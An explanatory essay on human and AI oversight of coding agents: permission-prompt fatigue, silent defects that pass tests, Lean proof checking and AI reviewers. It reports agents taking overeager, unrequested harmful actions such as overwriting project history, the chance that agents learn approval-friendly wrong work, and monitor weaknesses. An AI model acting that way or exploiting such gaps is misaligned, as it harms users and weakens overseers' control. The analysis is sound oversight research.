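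Few studies have measured error detection as prompts accumulate, so the fall from 17% to 5% is valuable evidence, but it has weaknesses. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. They worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they became worse at distinguishing bad commands from harmless ones or just more inclined to approve any command. The company also published the results to support a product that replaces these prompts with an AI check.

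Claude Code users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

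Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much. The comparison is also between people at different stages, and those who had bad early experiences may have stopped using the product.

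Among businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps to approve, so people may be checking the smallest share of actions on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to see.

Asking people to confirm an agent's actions more often is unlikely to help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that browse the web and found that repeated confirmations were a heavy burden. Users also couldn't tell whether the agent had checked the page for manipulative features before asking them to confirm.

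### When faulty code passes the tests

*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study, examined how people judge a finished piece of code rather than the single steps shown in permission prompts. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were busy ("When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one said), when little was at stake, or after the AI had done well for a while.

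In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible failure for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The visible failure made an automatic test fail and came with a comment explaining the problem, while the code with the silent defect passed the test. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it with their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

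One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error. A reviewer would find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
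|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by less targeted checking or by editing the code directly. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people saw the evidence but misread it.

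In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't use reviewers' confidence to decide which work needs a second look. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the difference must be the time it took to fix the code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

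In this small group, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers call this suggestive because only six people had a correct task in between.

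Another reason for doubt is that participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure gave a boost that wore off, detection should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%. Relaxed attention after a success might explain some of the drop, but chance or differences between the tasks could easily explain it too.

More encouragingly, the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They were no more likely than before to do any checking, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better. Practice may account for part of the improvement. The tasks were short and the researchers did not vary how much participants had to review, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would hold under a heavy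 caseload.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents generate plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read, so users approve things they haven't examined. With long use, people lose the skill and attention that review requires. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

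The claim about overload is well supported. Anthropic's testers caught less as prompts accumulated. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. The silent defects in the Python experiment show how that assumption can fail.

But fatigue doesn't explain most of the failures in Anthropic's test. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation, but even if these had kept everyone as fresh as at the start, detection would have risen only to about 17%. How the prompts presented the decision, or the testers' lack of a stake in it, seems to have mattered more.

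The evidence for lasting damage to skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Much of this research concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who oversee AI. The drop in doctors' unaided colonoscopy performance is more relevant to oversight, but other changes at the clinics may have contributed to it. In the Python experiment, frequent users of agents did no worse than others, but with only 36 participants it could easily have missed a real effect, and it measured skill only once.

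Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a potential problem. It is plausible because, in studies they cite, people preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them. Developers could test this hypothesis by training one version of an agent on approvals from fresh reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then comparing how often each produced convincing but wrong work.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervised the agent, though nobody knows whether they caught more of its errors.

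Some of their proposals address how reviews are set up as well as the reviewer's stamina. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the related changes together, giving the reviewer context that isolated prompts lack. Software could compare the agent's summary with the log of its actions. The reviewer should not be someone who benefits when the work is approved, which rules out many users who now approve their own agents' actions.

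### What carries over from scores and scans

Reviewers probably fall back on the default response with agents in much the same way. A permission prompt is an interruption like a drug alert, but the easy response is usually to approve, so the same fatigue produces a very low override rate instead of a high one.

Measures of checking are harder to apply to agents' work. A yes-or-no recommendation is either right or wrong, but a long program may contain several errors. If a reviewer finds one of three errors and sends the program back, that counts as a correct override. But if the reviewer approves the next version because the agent fixed that error, the other two still get through. Researchers would have to count how many errors reviewers catch rather than how many programs they reject.

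Asking people to judge first is also less practical when an agent does the work. A radiologist can form an opinion on a scan in under a minute, but a programmer who writes the whole program first has no need for the agent. Before looking at the work, a reviewer could instead write down a few tests it must pass, such as one for the charge with an equal refund. That would take much less time, but nobody has shown that it helps busy reviewers.

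People can often test an agent's work more easily than a scan reading or a bail decision. They can run a program with a new input and see the result in seconds, whereas a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. This advantage disappears when an error leaves no obvious trace, for example if an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person.

### When finished work outruns its readers

Mathematics shows how much of reviewers' work a machine can do when they can define correctness exactly. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke the argument in one and a construction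 that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 8 October, more than a dozen other manuscripts had also been revised, according to Signal Desk's *Mathematicians will need years to make sense of OpenAI’s latest drop* (2026).

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 without it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. If we assume that one specialist needs a week for each of the 400, reading them would take about nine working years. Specialists also can't easily replace one another, since an expert in geometry may be unable to check a paper on number theory.

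Lean has a small program called a *kernel* that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. It does the part of the review that people find slowest, without getting tired. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

The reviewer still has to decide whether the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper's title. If a conjecture concerns all whole numbers but the Lean version covers only even ones, the kernel will still accept a valid proof of the narrower claim. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the danger as a theorem that is true but off target. The risk is greater if an AI also writes the formal statement, as happens with AxiomProver, a system described in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*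 (2026). A person must then compare the translation with the original problem.

Checking the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. The statement might fit on a page when the proof runs to thousands of lines, although the reviewer must also check the definitions it uses. Someone should also confirm that the code contains no placeholder for an unproved step, which software can do. Xena said in November that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet done the necessary tests systematically.

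The kernel itself can have bugs, and AI agents have become very good at finding them. De Moura reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so people can check the same proof with several programs. One of these kernels has a computer-checked proof of consistency. Breitner, who created that kernel, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people turned to it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

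A correct proof may still leave mathematicians with little new understanding. A contributor to a Lean community discussion (2025) argued that machine-written proofs can pass every test yet lack the insight that people produce while working on a problem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages but warns that rushing it could do lasting damage. Proof-checking software can't decide which results are worth formalising or how they should fit together, so someone has to make those decisions.

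Few other fields can specify correctness this completely. The tests in the Python experiment did a similar job to Lean's kernel, but they checked only a few examples, so code that ignored refunds could pass. Better tests would reduce how much people have to read, but the reviewer would then have to judge whether the tests cover what the customer needs.

In software security, a queue can form after an AI has found flaws. Suppose an AI finds 5,000 flaws in other people's software and reports them to the maintainers, who have so far fixed only 200, or 4%.

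Some of the other reports may be recent, wrong or trivial. A maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else. An AI can help with all of these, but somebody still has to accept the change. If nobody reads a report, a real flaw stays in place, whereas a user can approve a permission prompt without reading it. A maintainer with too many reports should therefore start with the flaws that could do the most harm, even if others would be quicker to close.

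### When the reviewer is weaker than the system

More time may not help if the reviewer is less accurate than the AI system. For example, on very hard cases, an AI system might reach the right diagnosis 80% of the time, while a doctor working alone might reach it 40% of the time.

If the doctor reviews the AI's answers, the overrides have to be well chosen to raise accuracy. With many possible diagnoses, a doctor can correctly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one. The change in accuracy from overriding is

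G = e × h × q − (1 − e) × f

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *h* is the share of its errors that the doctor overrides, *q* is the share of those overrides that lead to the right diagnosis, and *f* is the share of the AI's correct answers that the doctor overrides.

In this example, *e* is 20%. Suppose the doctor rejects half of the AI's errors and finds the right diagnosis in 40% of those cases. Overriding then corrects 4% of all cases, so it lowers accuracy if the doctor also rejects more than 5% of the AI's right answers. The real limit is probably lower, because the cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder than average for the doctor. Most bail judges already do worse than a much simpler algorithm when they override it.

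But a doctor who suspects an error can order another test or ask a specialist instead of replacing the diagnosis, so a mistaken suspicion does much less harm. Review by a less capable person makes more sense if they can pause or redirect a decision than if they can only substitute their own answer.

Many decisions also depend on more than accuracy. A correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether an elderly patient would accept a risky operation for a chance of a longer life. The patient has to decide that, usually with help from someone who can explain the choice and answer for the treatment. Similarly, the person who gives a coding agent an instruction is the best source on what it meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its AI check had missed, it found that the check had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user had asked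 the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request didn't clearly permit it to overwrite the project's history.

Rare, severe failures are another reason to keep a person involved, because a high average score can hide them. But people often miss these failures. In the heart-sound study, participants caught only 58% of errors when the AI was wrong every time, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

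Reviewers might do better if they saw far fewer actions and had more time for each. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 13 hours, which would occupy just over two reviewers. A random 5% sample would need more staff and include only about four of the 80. However, the estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and a reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it. A company would therefore need to check a rule of reviewing only irreversible actions against its own incidents.

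### Letting AI do the first review

Another AI model can read every action before it takes effect and send people only the doubtful ones. OpenAI does this with Codex, its coding agent, which normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

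At two minutes each, people would have needed 24 hours to review all 720 requests. The three that reached them would have taken six minutes, but nobody reads the 713 approvals. In tests on artificial examples, the AI reviewer rejected 90% of actions that were harmful because the agent was overeager. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to protect against a model that hides its intentions.

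In Anthropic's experiment, the AI check in the company's "auto mode" blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the human testers blocked 143. The AI check's performance did not change with session length.

The testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI check let through, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that were hard for the AI therefore seem to have been hard for people as well. Adding the testers' decisions to the AI's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

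Real errors may be harder to catch than the commands in that test. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested the AI check on 52 overeager actions from its own employees' sessions, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

Applying those two rates to 10,000 actions with 100 errors gives a rough comparison with the other options, assuming the errors are of the kind the AI check looks for.

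| What people read | Actions read | Reviewers needed | Wrong actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 56 | 100 |
| A random 5% | 500 | 3 | 5 |
| Actions that the AI check blocks | 123 | Fewer than 1 | 83 |

Under these assumptions, the AI check shows a single reviewer 83 errors, more than 16 times as many as the random sample. About two-thirds of the actions the reviewer sees are wrong, which should also weaken the tendency to miss rare targets. But the other 17 errors are among the 9,877 actions that the AI approved, and a random audit of 500 of these would include fewer than one error on average. People could also become less careful with work that the AI has approved, as mammogram readers did when an AI had not marked a cancer.

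An AI reviewer is most useful if it doesn't share the agent's mistakes. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its AI check, so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision. Including them, along with the results of the agent's actions, made the check worse at spotting overeager behaviour. Withholding explanations is an easy way to make a review more independent, and it would suit human reviewers too, especially since ChatGPT's explanations made hurried people worse at judging advice about hotel reviews. It doesn't help when the agent and the AI reviewer have the same gap in their knowledge, which is a reason to use models from different developers.

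Evidence from live use also favours AI review, but less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work in each, and an AI model graded the harm.

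Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice will help only if users review those changes far more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.
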